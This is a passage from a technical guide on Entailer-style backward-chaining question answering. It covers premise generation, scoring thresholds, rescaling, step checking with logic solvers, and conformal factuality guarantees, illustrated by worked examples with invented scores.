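Cheng and colleagues used generated premises to search for evidence. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B write premises for hypotheses that each need several pieces of evidence, added the premises to the search queries, and measured how much of the needed evidence appeared in the top five results. The table averages their figures over four search methods. WiCE consists of claims from Wikipedia, and the questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several passages.

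| Dataset | Hypothesis alone | Hypothesis plus premises |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| WiCE | 61.6% | 56.8% |
| HotpotQA | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| MuSiQue | 62.0% | 69.6% |

Cheng and colleagues call the improvement from premises consistent, which seems too generous. Premises helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two, and the overall gain was less than one percentage point. Premises still did better on average than the three alternatives, which were writing a whole passage about the hypothesis and two ways of splitting it into smaller claims. The large gain on MuSiQue probably comes from hypotheses that name things indirectly, such as "the maker of the Acura Legend", because a premise that names Honda gives the search a name to look for.

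This is evidence that model-written premises are often on the right topic, but not that they are true. A false premise, such as one that names Toyota as the maker of the Acura Legend, could still retrieve the right page.

*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that checks a model's written reasoning and, when a step lacks support, prompts for several candidate premises. It translates each candidate into a logical formula, removes those that contradict what is already established, and joins the rest. Entailer instead keeps one complete set of premises. VeriCoT's consistency check is weaker than Entailer's truth check, because a false premise can be consistent with everything established so far.

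### Reusing premises across questions

Entailer writes its premises from scratch for every question, so it may produce the same fact about metals many times in slightly different words. Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Microtheories*, collect a model's premises into a reusable set, which they call a microtheory. They prompted GPT-4 to turn each option of a training question into a statement, list at least six relevant facts, and write a proof of the option it judged correct. They then threw away the proofs and processed the facts:

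1. Keep general facts and drop those about a particular question, such as "the man is running".
2. Remove paraphrases, and facts that follow from another fact in the pool.
3. Run a program that builds chains from the remaining facts, and use the results to select a small set that supports as many training answers as possible.

For 854 school science questions, this reduced 20,561 facts to 8,722 before the final selection. The program could support the correct answers to 744 of the questions, and 800 well-chosen facts were enough for all 744. More than half of the 8,722 facts never appeared in any chain.

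Weir and colleagues then added the facts to Wikipedia and had the program answer new science questions by building chains from the combined text. With Wikipedia alone, it could support 84% of the correct answers, and it chose among the options with 69.2% accuracy. Adding all 20,561 facts raised these figures to 92% and 78%. Adding a selection of 1,000 facts raised accuracy to 73%, while adding 100 or 500 generally made no difference.

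The approach suits subjects where a few principles answer many questions. Weir and colleagues estimate that about 940 training questions would produce a pool with something relevant to 90% of new science questions. For medical exam questions, they estimate about 8,950, because so many depend on facts about particular diseases.

Unlike Entailer, this procedure does not ask the model whether each fact is true, so a false fact in the pool could support wrong answers to many questions. But an expert can read 1,000 sentences and correct each error once, which is impossible when the system writes new premises for every question.

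### Faults to look for

It helps to read a few dozen sets of premises before tuning anything else, because some faults are easy to recognise at this stage.

A premise can simply restate the hypothesis. For example, Entailer supported "An example of data collection is speaking with a witness" with the premise "An example of data collection is interviewing a witness". If the model is wrong about the hypothesis, it will probably be wrong about the premise too, so the chain adds almost no evidence. Neither of Entailer's checks is designed to catch this, since the premise can be true and the hypothesis follows from it. A builder could reject premises that are too similar to the hypothesis, using the kind of similarity measure that removes paraphrases from a microtheory.

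**A premise is irrelevant.** One set of premises explaining how erosion made the Grand Canyon so wide included "The Grand Canyon is a landscape". Removing it hardly weakens the argument. The system may spend time looking for further support for such premises, and each one gives the chain another chance to fail.

The model may invent a false premise to support a hypothesis. For the hypothesis that spiders give live birth, Kassner and colleagues show the premises "a spider is a rodent" and "rodents give live birth". The inference is valid and the second premise is true, so the model has to reject the first to avoid the false conclusion. REFLEX also generates premises for the negation of each statement, in this case that spiders do not give live birth.

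Models can accept a hypothesis even when a premise it needs is missing. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet both accepted that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer follows from the single premise that it is a hemisphere of the earth. They seem to have filled the gap from their own knowledge. On EntailmentBank, GPT-4o correctly rejected only 34.4% of the premise sets that lacked some of the needed facts.

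These faults were common in the output of general-purpose models from 2023. In Weir and colleagues' annotation study, only 27% of about 1,000 premise sets written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT adequately supported the hypothesis. Of all the sets, 49% contained an irrelevant premise and 36% a redundant one, which adds nothing once the others are there. Of the sets that the annotators also checked for truth, 28% contained a false premise. The sample deliberately included hypotheses for wrong answers, where good support should be impossible, and current models may well do better. Still, a builder should expect to discard much of what the generator writes.

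## Scoring premises and steps, and setting the threshold

Entailer filters its generated premises with two kinds of score: a direct score for each premise, and a step score for the set as a whole. In the pseudocode that Tafjord and colleagues provide for a single step, these scores lead to a choice in two stages:

1. Discard the set if any direct score, or the step score, is below 0.5.
2. Multiply all the scores in each remaining set, and keep the set with the highest product.

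Here are three sets of premises for one hypothesis, with invented scores:

| Set | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Step | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 | Wins |
| B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.48 | Discarded |
| C | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.13 | Survives |

If the model had not written set A, set C would be selected, even though set B's product is more than three times as high. Set B fails because one of its scores is just below the threshold, while all three of set C's scores are just above it. The lowest product that can pass is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for two premises and a step, and half that for three premises and a step.

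A chain this weak will score below any decent chain for another option. But if no other option has a surviving chain, the system will return the weak chain's option and display its premises as reasons, even though the model judged each premise about as likely to be false as true. So it is worth showing users the score as well as the chain.

Above 0.5, the model is more likely to reply "true" than "false". This threshold matches the Entailer paper's definition of a belief, and the paper reports no test of other values. A higher threshold is worth trying if avoiding false premises matters more than answering every question.

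### Raising the threshold

The next table shows eight premises with invented scores. Each is the weaker premise in the only set the model wrote for some hypothesis. The other premise in the set is true, and both it and the step score 0.99, so whether the hypothesis keeps its chain depends on the score in the table.

| Premise | Actually true? | Score | At 0.5 | At 0.8 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
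| Metals conduct electricity | Yes | 0.99 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Frogs are amphibians | Yes | 0.98 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Glass is a liquid | No | 0.96 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Magnets attract steel | Yes | 0.92 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Copper is magnetic | No | 0.85 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Ice is less dense than seawater | Yes | 0.72 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| A whale is a fish | No | 0.64 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
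| The moon makes its own light | No | 0.55 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| *False premises kept* | | | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| *Hypotheses with no chain* | | | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 removes three of the four false premises, but also two of the four true ones. The false premise "Glass is a liquid" remains because a threshold can't remove a false statement that the model is sure of. How often models are confidently wrong depends on the model and the subject.

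Sampling several sets of premises makes up for some of the lost chains, but less so as the threshold rises. If a stricter threshold cuts each set's chance of passing from 50% to 20%, the chance that six independent sets all fail rises from under 2% to 26%.

A threshold can change the answer only if it is higher than the best chain's product. The answer comes from the chain with the highest product, so the threshold would have to remove that chain. Since no score is above 1, a chain's product can't be higher than its smallest score. A chain with a product of 0.84 therefore has no score below 0.84, and survives any threshold up to that value.

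When the threshold does affect the answer, it can replace a higher-scoring chain with a lower-scoring one. At a threshold of 0.8, a chain with scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75 (product 0.74) is rejected, and one with three scores of 0.85 (product 0.61) can take its place. For one-step chains, the threshold mainly determines which chains the system shows. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide for tuning it. A better method is to label a sample of chains by hand, then count the false leaves and unanswered questions at each setting.

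If a hypothesis loses all its chains, its chain score is 0, which means only that the system found no proof. Tafjord and colleagues distinguish this from a direct score of 0, which means "definitely false". One of their examples is "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System", which the model is already very confident about. Breaking it into premises about mass doesn't make it easier to judge, and a strict threshold could leave this true statement with no chain.

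A builder should not treat a low chain score as a "no". For a true-or-false question, the system should look for chains that support the statement and chains that support its negation. If it finds neither, it should report that it found no support either way.

### Scores bunched near 0 and 1

A threshold of 0.95 sounds much stricter than one of 0.8, but the difference is small if few scores fall between them. Kassner and colleagues found that the raw scores from Entailer's model are highly skewed towards 0 and 1. Their system, REFLEX, which resolves conflicts among a model's beliefs, spreads out the top of the scale with this formula:

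rescaled score = exp(k(c − 1))

c is the model's confidence in its verdict, so a firm "false" also has a high c. The constant k controls how fast the value falls as confidence drops below 1. Kassner and colleagues tuned nine settings on EntailmentBank's development questions, which they kept separate from the test questions. They chose k = 9 for statements and k = 36 for steps.

| Raw confidence | Statement (k = 9) | Step (k = 36) |
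|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

REFLEX also multiplies the step values by 1.02, which the table leaves out. With these settings, a step has almost no influence unless the model gives it a score close to 1. Presumably these settings worked best in tuning because the model gives high scores to too many bad steps.

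Rescaling keeps scores in the same order, so it makes no difference when a threshold is applied to each score separately. Discarding premises with a raw score below 0.9 is the same as discarding those with a rescaled score below 0.41. Rescaling does matter when a system combines scores. REFLEX, for example, looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty, and the penalty for overturning one of the model's verdicts equals the confidence in that verdict. Suppose it can remove a conflict by overturning either one verdict with a confidence of 0.99 or two with a confidence of 0.6 each. With raw scores, the penalties are 0.99 and 1.2, so REFLEX overturns the single confident verdict. After rescaling, they are about 0.91 and 0.05, so it overturns the two doubtful ones.

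REFLEX adds costs, whereas Entailer multiplies scores. If a builder put rescaled scores into Entailer's product, the result would depend only on the total amount by which the raw scores fall short of 1. Any value of k shared by premises and steps would rank the chains in the same order. With REFLEX's two values of k, a shortfall in the step would count four times as much as the same shortfall in a premise.

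The rescaled numbers are settings that worked well on one set of questions, not probabilities, so a statement at 0.41 does not have a 41% chance of being true. These settings may not work as well on other questions. REFLEX was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than the plain model on the development questions, but only 0.5 points more accurate on EntailmentBank's test questions. Some of that difference may be chance, but it is a good reason to test a tuned threshold on questions that weren't used to tune it.

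### Product or minimum

Another way to score a set is by its weakest part. The two methods can disagree:

| Scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.90 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.75 | 0.735 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the set with one doubtful part slightly higher, while taking the minimum ranks the set with even scores clearly higher. Entailer in effect uses both, because it discards any set whose minimum score is below 0.5.

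If each score were the true probability that its part is correct, and errors were independent, the product of the scores would be the probability that the whole set is correct. Independence is doubtful when one model has written and judged all the premises, because a mistake about what a magnet attracts may well make it wrong about two premises at once. The probability that the whole set is correct would equal the lowest score if errors overlapped as much as possible, and 1 minus the sum of the scores' shortfalls from 1 if they never overlapped.

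These limits are 0.70 and 0.90 for the even set, and 0.73 and 0.75 for the other set. So even perfectly calibrated scores would not be enough to determine which set is more likely to be correct.

The product also penalises length. If every score is 0.95, a set of two premises and a step gets 0.86, and a set of four premises and a step gets 0.77. This is reasonable if each premise is a separate chance of error, but splitting a vague premise into two clear ones can lower the score. The minimum has the opposite fault, because a set with many slightly doubtful premises can score as high as a set with only one.

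An experiment by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, shows how much the length penalty can matter. Their system stops a model's reasoning when the estimated risk of a false claim gets too high. They tried several ways of combining the risks of single claims, each with a threshold meant to keep at least 90% of outputs free of false claims. Adding the risks is close to multiplying the claims' scores when the risks are small, and using the highest risk is equivalent to using the lowest score. They also trained a small neural network to combine the risks.

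| Share of claims kept | Competition maths | School maths | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of risks | 1.8% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Highest risk | 35.7% | 25.1% | 18.4% |
| Trained network | 34.8% | 26.9% | 25.3% |

All nine results met the 90% target, within the one-point tolerance that Wang and colleagues allowed. The sum was far too cautious because it grows with every claim. Entailer usually compares sets of about the same size, so this problem should be much smaller there. A builder who expects long chains should still test the minimum, or a trained combination, before settling on the product.

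### Truth leaks into the step score

The BARDA dataset by Clark and colleagues tests whether a model can judge a step's validity separately from the truth of its statements. Each of the 3,000 steps has labels for whether the step is valid and whether each statement in it is true. In one type of example, all the statements are true but the step is invalid. For instance, the premises that armor is made of metal and that metal conducts heat don't imply that armor conducts electricity, because neither premise mentions electricity.

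GPT-4 judged 79.2% of the steps correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on whether the statements were true:

| | All statements true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 92.1% | 75.2% |
| Invalid steps | 42.1% | 90.0% |

GPT-4 accepted more than half of the invalid steps whose statements were all true. Such steps make up 18% of the dataset but account for about half of GPT-4's mistakes. The other models did worse, correctly rejecting 34.0% of these steps for the full version of GPT-3, 31.1% for GPT-3.5 and 10.4% for the small GPT-3 curie. GPT-4 was also more likely to reject valid steps if they contained something false.

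BARDA counts the conclusion as one of the statements, which matters for question answering. A wrong option's hypothesis is false, so invalid steps that support it belong in the bottom right cell, where GPT-4 did well. Invalid steps that support the right option can fall in the bottom left cell. This suggests that the leak harms explanations more than answers, because the system may pick the right option but justify it with premises that don't support it. Wrong options could also benefit if the model mistakenly judges the hypothesis true, since it may then judge the step as if the conclusion were true. In either case, the step score partly repeats the model's direct judgment of the hypothesis, when the chain was supposed to provide independent support.

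These results are from 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. GPT-4o, from 2024, still had a related weakness in the INTEGROUND experiments, where it accepted most premise sets that lacked a needed fact. Anyone choosing a model for step checking can test it on BARDA, which is public, and look at the four cells separately.

Another easy test is to replace the key nouns with invented words. A model that accepts "Daxes are made of wug, wug conducts heat, so daxes conduct electricity" is not checking the inference. The test can reject steps that legitimately rely on background knowledge, so it works best on steps whose stated premises are meant to be sufficient.

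### A logic solver instead of a step score

*VeriCoT* describes a stricter way to check steps. A language model translates each step of a written argument into a logical formula, and a program called Z3 checks whether that formula follows from the earlier ones. In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the next step is that he is at most 18 years old in 2023. This does not follow by logic alone, so the system prompts the language model for a missing premise and gets the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Z3 can then prove the step.

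"At most 15" would not follow from the rule. The paper calls this a contradiction, but the two are compatible, since anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The step would fail the check unless the system found another premise to support it.

The paper's tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three datasets: ProofWriter (small collections of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions), and SARA (questions about tax law).

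| Dataset | Arguments that passed | Correct answers overall | Correct answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

A pass is good evidence of a correct answer on ProofWriter, where the questions already resemble formal logic, but adds little on BioASQ. In all three datasets, most arguments fail. When the system was not allowed to add missing premises, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%, which suggests that ordinary reasoning leaves a lot unstated.

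Entailer's belt buckle chain would fail too, because its steps are not strictly valid. To get from metal buckles to magnetic ones, the solver would need another premise, such as "Belt buckles are often made of magnetic metal". Requiring strict validity can be useful because it turns a hidden assumption into a sentence the model can score for truth.

A solver replaces only the step score. The added premises can be false, so they still need direct scores or some other check, and *VeriCoT* includes an optional check by a language model. The translation can also be wrong, in which case Z3 has proved something other than what the sentence means. Because the solver doesn't give steps a graded score, a system that uses it has to rank the surviving chains by their premises alone.

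### Thresholds for a stated error rate

None of the thresholds chosen by hand says how often the surviving chains will be wrong. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to choose a threshold for an error rate fixed in advance. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to text written by language models. Their system splits an answer into separate claims, scores each claim, and deletes those below a threshold. The procedure for setting the threshold is:

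1. Choose an acceptable error rate, α.
2. Run the system on n questions and have people label every claim as correct or not.
3. For each question, find the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims. This is just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest. Use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose there are nine questions and α is 0.2. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the highest-scoring false claims, one for each question, score 0.12, 0.31, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.81, 0.88 and 0.97, the threshold goes just above the eighth score, 0.88.

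This works because a tenth question from the same source, if nothing distinguishes it from the other nine, has a lowest safe threshold that is equally likely to fall in any of the ten possible places in the order. That threshold is not yet known, but the chance that it is no higher than the eighth of the nine known thresholds is 8 in 10. In general, the probability that all the remaining claims are correct is at least 1 − α and, under mild extra conditions, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

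The guarantee does not require the scores to be probabilities, so it holds even if they are skewed or random. With bad scores, however, the threshold has to be very high, and the system then deletes many true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets. For short biographies, the method raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For maths problems, removing a tenth raised it by about the same amount.

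They also split each dataset in half many times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The results matched the target on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Someone who labels only 25 questions and aims for 80% could easily get 70% or 90%.

### From separate claims to chains

Deleting single claims works for a biography, but in an argument it can remove something that a later claim depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each remaining claim to follow from the claims before it, together with the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. For each possible threshold, the method deletes the risky claims and then any claim that depended on them, directly or indirectly. The threshold comes from the same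 ranking argument as before, and the guarantee has the same form but now applies to the reasoning as a whole.

On competition maths problems, the method reached 90% while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Under this stricter standard, Mohri and Hashimoto's original method missed its target. An error-free argument can still be incomplete. With a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer.

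Later papers criticise parts of this approach. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies between claims may not be available in practice. This is less of a problem for Entailer, whose chains record which premises support which statement, although a recorded step can still be invalid. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) attributes excessive deletion to hand-crafted scores and proposes learning the scores instead. When Wang and colleagues ran the method of Rubin-Toles and colleagues on a set of general questions, it kept only 17% of the claims on average, and often none. Their alternative, stopping early, does not transfer directly to backward chaining, because the conclusion comes first and stopping early leaves it without support.

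An Entailer-style system can't usefully delete one premise from a step, because the conclusion may depend on all of them. A simple adaptation is to treat the winning chain as a single claim. The builder runs the system on the labelled questions and has people check each winning chain. Withholding a flawed chain requires a threshold just above its score, while a sound chain requires no threshold. The builder sorts these values to get a cut-off, and the system withholds any winning chain that scores below it.

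Reliability should be measured by running the whole system, not by labelling a random sample of premises. With four options and six sets of premises per option, the system picks the highest-scoring of up to 24 sets. This selection favours premises that the model scores too highly, so a random sample would make the system look more reliable than it is.

For multiple-choice questions, the same kind of guarantee can apply to the options. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that returns a set of options containing the right one with probability at least 1 − α. A system built this way could return two options, each with its chain, when it can't safely rule out either.

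### What the guarantee leaves out

A 90% guarantee limits the system to showing flawed chains on 10% of all questions, with a withheld chain counted as a success. The share of flawed chains among those a user sees can be higher. If the system withholds its chain for 60% of questions and shows a flawed chain for 10%, a quarter of the chains it shows are flawed.

The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested systems that answer from reference texts when this condition fails. When they set the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a smaller model, the share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, most of all in maths. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also pushed this share far below the target. Including enough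 false claims in the labelled data fixed this, but left many more outputs empty.

Entailer writes premises for every wrong option, so it regularly handles plausible false claims. The labelled questions should therefore match those the system will face in the number of options and the kind of wrong answers. The builder should also set the threshold again after any change to the generator, the checking model or the prompts.

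### Models that give no probabilities

With an open-weight model, a builder can read the probabilities of "true" and "false" directly. A general-purpose model may also assign some probability to other replies, such as "It depends", so a sensible score is the probability of "true" divided by the total for "true" and "false". If a commercial service returns only text, the builder needs another way to get a score.

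One option is to ask the model for a score between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues found that this worked better than asking for a yes or no, and that combining five responses helped further. Asking the model to reason first or to highlight evidence brought no reliable improvement.

Another way to score a claim is to count how many other answers to the same question contain it, as Mohri and Hashimoto did with five more answers from GPT-4. This worked well for whole answers, but it suits premises less, because a true premise may be missing from the other answers if they use different arguments. For premises, it is better to ask the model several times whether the statement is true and use the share of "true" replies. If the model answers in one word and the temperature is 1, this share estimates the probability the model assigns to "true", which the service doesn't reveal.

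Five replies allow only six possible scores, so the estimate is coarse and ties are common. Mohri and Hashimoto broke ties with the model's stated confidence. A statement to which the model would reply "true" 90% of the time gets five "true" replies out of five only 59% of the time, so a threshold of 0.95 would often discard it. A four-option question with six sets per option needs 72 checks, or 360 replies at five per check.

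A small specialised model may be enough for the step score. Chen and colleagues tested a model trained only to judge whether one text supports another, and found that it matched or beat much larger language models at scoring biographies, with far less computation. An Entailer-style system would use the premises as the supporting text and the hypothesis as the claim. This differs from checking a biography against a Wikipedia page, so the model would need to be tested on it separately.

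The direct scores should still come from the model that answers the question, or the chain no longer shows what that model believes.

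## Extending the chain and choosing the answer

Once the checks have left a hypothesis with one best step, Entailer could stop and use that step's product as the chain score. If the settings allow deeper chains, it first looks for reasons to support each premise. Tafjord and colleagues do this with a recursive procedure, in which the system handles each premise much as it handled the hypothesis, then does the same with that premise's own premises.

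### The procedure

In the simplified version below, depth is 0 for a hypothesis, 1 for its premises, 2 for their premises, and so on.

```
support(statement, depth):
 1   direct = direct score of the statement
 2   if depth = limit: return direct             (leaf)
 3   step = best surviving step for the statement
 4   if there is none: return direct             (leaf; open at depth 0)
 5   if step score <= direct and depth > 0: return direct    (leaf)
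 6   total = step score
 7   for each premise in the step:
 8       total = total x support(premise, depth + 1)
 9   if total > direct or depth = 0: return total    (keep the chain)
10   return direct                               (leaf; drop the chain)
```

The program runs this once for each hypothesis and returns the option with the highest result.

Line 3 stands for the previous two stages, which generate sets of premises and select the best set that passes the 0.5 rule. Lines 7 and 8 are the recursion. Line 9 is the stopping rule, under which the system keeps a sub-chain only if it supports the premise more strongly than the model's direct verdict does. Otherwise the premise becomes a leaf.

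Line 5 saves work without changing the result. A chain's product cannot exceed its step score, so if the step score is no higher than the direct score, the sub-chain cannot score higher than the direct answer on line 9, and the system can skip it.

Lines 5 and 9 make an exception for depth 0, so every hypothesis must have at least one step. The main text of the Entailer paper describes every statement's score as the larger of its direct score and its chain score, and the exception for the hypothesis appears only in a note to the pseudocode. A system built from the main text alone can therefore choose an option that has no chain.

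The depth limit on line 2 also comes from the paper's text, not its pseudocode. Without it, the recursion might never end. For example, "Armor is made of metal" could lead to "Armor is made of steel", which could lead back to "Armor is made of metal". Such circles can still occur within the limit, so it is worth rejecting any premise that repeats a statement above it.

Another difference is that lines 5 and 9 of the published version compare *confidences*. A direct score of 0.3 counts as a confidence of 0.7, because the model is 70% sure that the statement is false. This has no effect below the top of the chain, because every premise that reaches these comparisons has already scored at least 0.5, and from 0.5 upwards the score and the confidence are equal.

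### A suit of armor

Tafjord and colleagues give "A suit of armor conducts electricity" as a case where chaining works well. The model's judgment of the sentence itself is uncertain, but it assigns high confidence to the premises that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. The scores below and the two premises about steel are invented.

| Statement | Direct score | Score of its best step | Outcome |
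|---|---|---|---|
| A suit of armor conducts electricity | 0.55 | 0.96 | Forced to have a chain |
| – A suit of armor is made of metal | 0.97 | 0.99 | Sub-chain kept |
| – – A suit of armor is made of steel | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leaf |
| – – Steel is a metal | 0.993 | 0.97 | Leaf |
| – Metals conduct electricity | 0.98 | 0.95 | Leaf |

With one step, the chain score is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.96, or 0.913. The system then tries to extend the chain from the first premise. The model writes the two premises about steel, and the step from them scores 0.99. This is above the first premise's direct score of 0.97, so the system continues. Neither steel premise has a step that could beat its direct score, so both become leaves. The system keeps the sub-chain because its score, 0.99 × 0.993 × 0.99 = 0.9732, is also above 0.97. For "Metals conduct electricity", the system stops at line 5 because the best step scores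 only 0.95. The final chain score is 0.9732 × 0.98 × 0.96, or 0.916.

Suppose the rival option is a wooden shield, and the model gives "A wooden shield conducts electricity" a direct score of 0.60. Its best attempt at a chain combines "A wooden shield is made of wood" (0.99) with "Wood conducts electricity" (0.04). The second premise scores far below 0.5, so the system discards the set. If the other sets fail too, the shield has no chain and the system returns the armor. Direct answering would have returned the shield, because its direct score of 0.60 is higher than the armor's 0.55.

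Nearly all of the improvement came from the first step, which raised the armor score from 0.55 to 0.913. The extension added 0.003 and could not have added much, since the step score capped the result at 0.96. The extension mainly gives the user another layer of reasons. Deeper chains made no significant difference to accuracy in the paper's tests.

The more certain the model is of a statement, the harder it is for a sub-chain to beat the statement's direct score. Two premises and a step that each score 0.85 are enough to beat a direct score of 0.60, since their product is 0.614. To beat 0.97, they need to score about 0.99 each (0.9703). This is why Entailer stops at statements the model strongly believes. Even so, it extended most chains beyond one level. Of the chains behind its 500 OBQA answers, 162 had one level, 232 had two and 106 had three. For the 557 QuaRTz questions, 123 had one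 level, 256 had two and 178 had three. Entailer keeps a sub-chain for any gain, however small, so some of those extra levels may have raised the score as little as the one about steel did. A builder who wants shorter explanations could require a minimum gain, say 0.01.

### Premises that never get a hearing

The 0.5 rule applies before the recursion, so it removes any premise that the model first scores below 0.5, even if the recursion might have produced reasons for it.

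The armor sentence shows how uneven this is. As a hypothesis, it would reach 0.916 even if its direct score were 0.45, because the system always looks for a first step. If the same sentence appeared as a premise for "Wearing a suit of armor in a thunderstorm is dangerous", again with a direct score of 0.45, the system would discard the whole set of premises without looking for the ones about metal that would have raised its score.

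Dalvi Mishra and colleagues report a case from TeachMe in which the question is what a plant needs to enjoy the product of a rain storm. The right answer is xylem, the tissue that carries water up from the roots. The model wrote a good chain for xylem but then gave the true premise "Xylem carries water from the roots of a plant to the leaves" a score of 0.045. TeachMe instead chose dirt, based on the premises "Clouds produce rain" and "A plant requires dirt to grow".

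That premise would have failed any sensible threshold. The REFLEX system of Kassner and colleagues is more likely to handle such cases correctly, because it expands premises whether or not the model accepts them and can later reverse the model's judgment. This requires a far larger search, typically around 600 statements per question.

A compromise that takes less computation is to hold premises scoring between, say, 0.3 and 0.5, expand each of them once, and apply the 0.5 rule to the result. The choice between scores and confidences then matters, because a sub-chain for a premise that scores 0.3 has to beat 0.3 if scores are compared, but 0.7 if confidences are compared. The higher threshold seems right, since the model has just answered "no". A chain that contains a premise accepted this way is also no longer truthful in the paper's sense, so the interface should mark the premise as one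 that the model rejected when asked directly.

### Scores that can only rise

If the top step is fixed, each premise gets either its direct score or a higher one. Extending the chain can therefore raise a hypothesis's score but never lower it, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

In the penny chain, "Copper is magnetic" has an invented score of 0.85. If the model also believes that copper is a metal (0.99) and that metals are magnetic (0.93), and scores the inference step at 0.98, the sub-chain scores 0.902. This raises the score of the false premise, and therefore of the conclusion that a magnet attracts a penny. If the model had produced only weak reasons for the premise, the system would have discarded them and kept 0.85, so a failure to find good reasons never counts against a premise.

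Deeper chains improve the choice of answer only if they raise the scores of right options more than those of wrong ones. They also inflate scores overall, because at every premise the system takes the larger of two imperfect estimates, which favours whichever happens to be too high. A threshold set for one-step chains will therefore be too lenient for three-level chains, even with the same model and questions.

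### One top step per hypothesis

The system picks the top step by its one-step product and only then explores the premises. It never goes back to the sets that came second. Here are two sets for the armor, again with invented scores:

| Set | Premises | Step | Product at first | After extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
| B | 0.80, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.784 | 0.960 |

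Set B has one doubtful premise, whose score a sub-chain would raise from 0.80 to 0.98. Set B would then score higher than set A, but Entailer discards it before building the sub-chain. This is unfortunate, because further reasoning is useful precisely when a doubtful premise has good reasons behind it.

The obvious remedy is to extend two or three sets per hypothesis. A set's chain score cannot exceed its step score, so the system can skip any set whose step score is below the best chain score found so far. With set A at 0.916, set B is still worth extending because its step score is 0.99, but a third set with a step score of 0.90 could not win.

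The same reasoning works between answer options. Once the armor option has a chain scoring 0.916, any rival whose top step scores lower cannot win, however good its premises are. Entailer's pseudocode does not use this shortcut. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2024) uses a version of it in a backward-chaining system whose chains must end in a trusted text. That system expands a set of premises only if the set's step score is higher than the best chain score so far. The shortcut makes wrong answers harder to debug because the losing chains are shallow or missing.

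### When no chain survives

If one option has no surviving chain, as with the wooden shield, it loses. Choosing an answer is harder when no option has a surviving chain.

The published pseudocode selects the best of the sets that passed and requires a hypothesis to have at least one step, but it gives no instruction for when no set passed. The released materials do not settle this either. The model card for the Allen Institute for AI's *entailer-11b* describes what the trained model does but not the search around it, and the release page, *Data for "Entailer"* (2022), has the paper's abstract and a licence. The model card links to a code repository for details, which is the place to check for anyone trying to reproduce the published results exactly.

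The counts of chain depths add up to 500 and 557, the number of questions in each test, so every question ended with a chain of at least one step. Either some set always survived, which is plausible when the model writes six per option, or the program had a fallback that the paper does not mention.

A builder has to decide, because the default can be bad. If the program gives each failed option a score of 0 and picks the largest, it will usually return whichever option comes first, and nobody will notice. There are several better responses:

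| Response | Does a chain decide the answer? | Does the model judge the premises true? |
|---|---|---|
| Generate more sets of premises | Yes | Yes |
| Lower a strict threshold, but not below 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lower the threshold below 0.5 | Yes | Not all of them |
| Answer directly | No | There is no chain |
| Abstain | There is no answer | There is no chain |

Generating more sets is the natural first step, since it only takes more time. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 is harmless. Below 0.5, the chain still determines the answer, so it is faithful in that sense, but it contains premises that the model judges false. If the step score is below 0.5, the model judges that the answer does not follow from the reasons given. Any change should apply to every option to keep the comparison fair.

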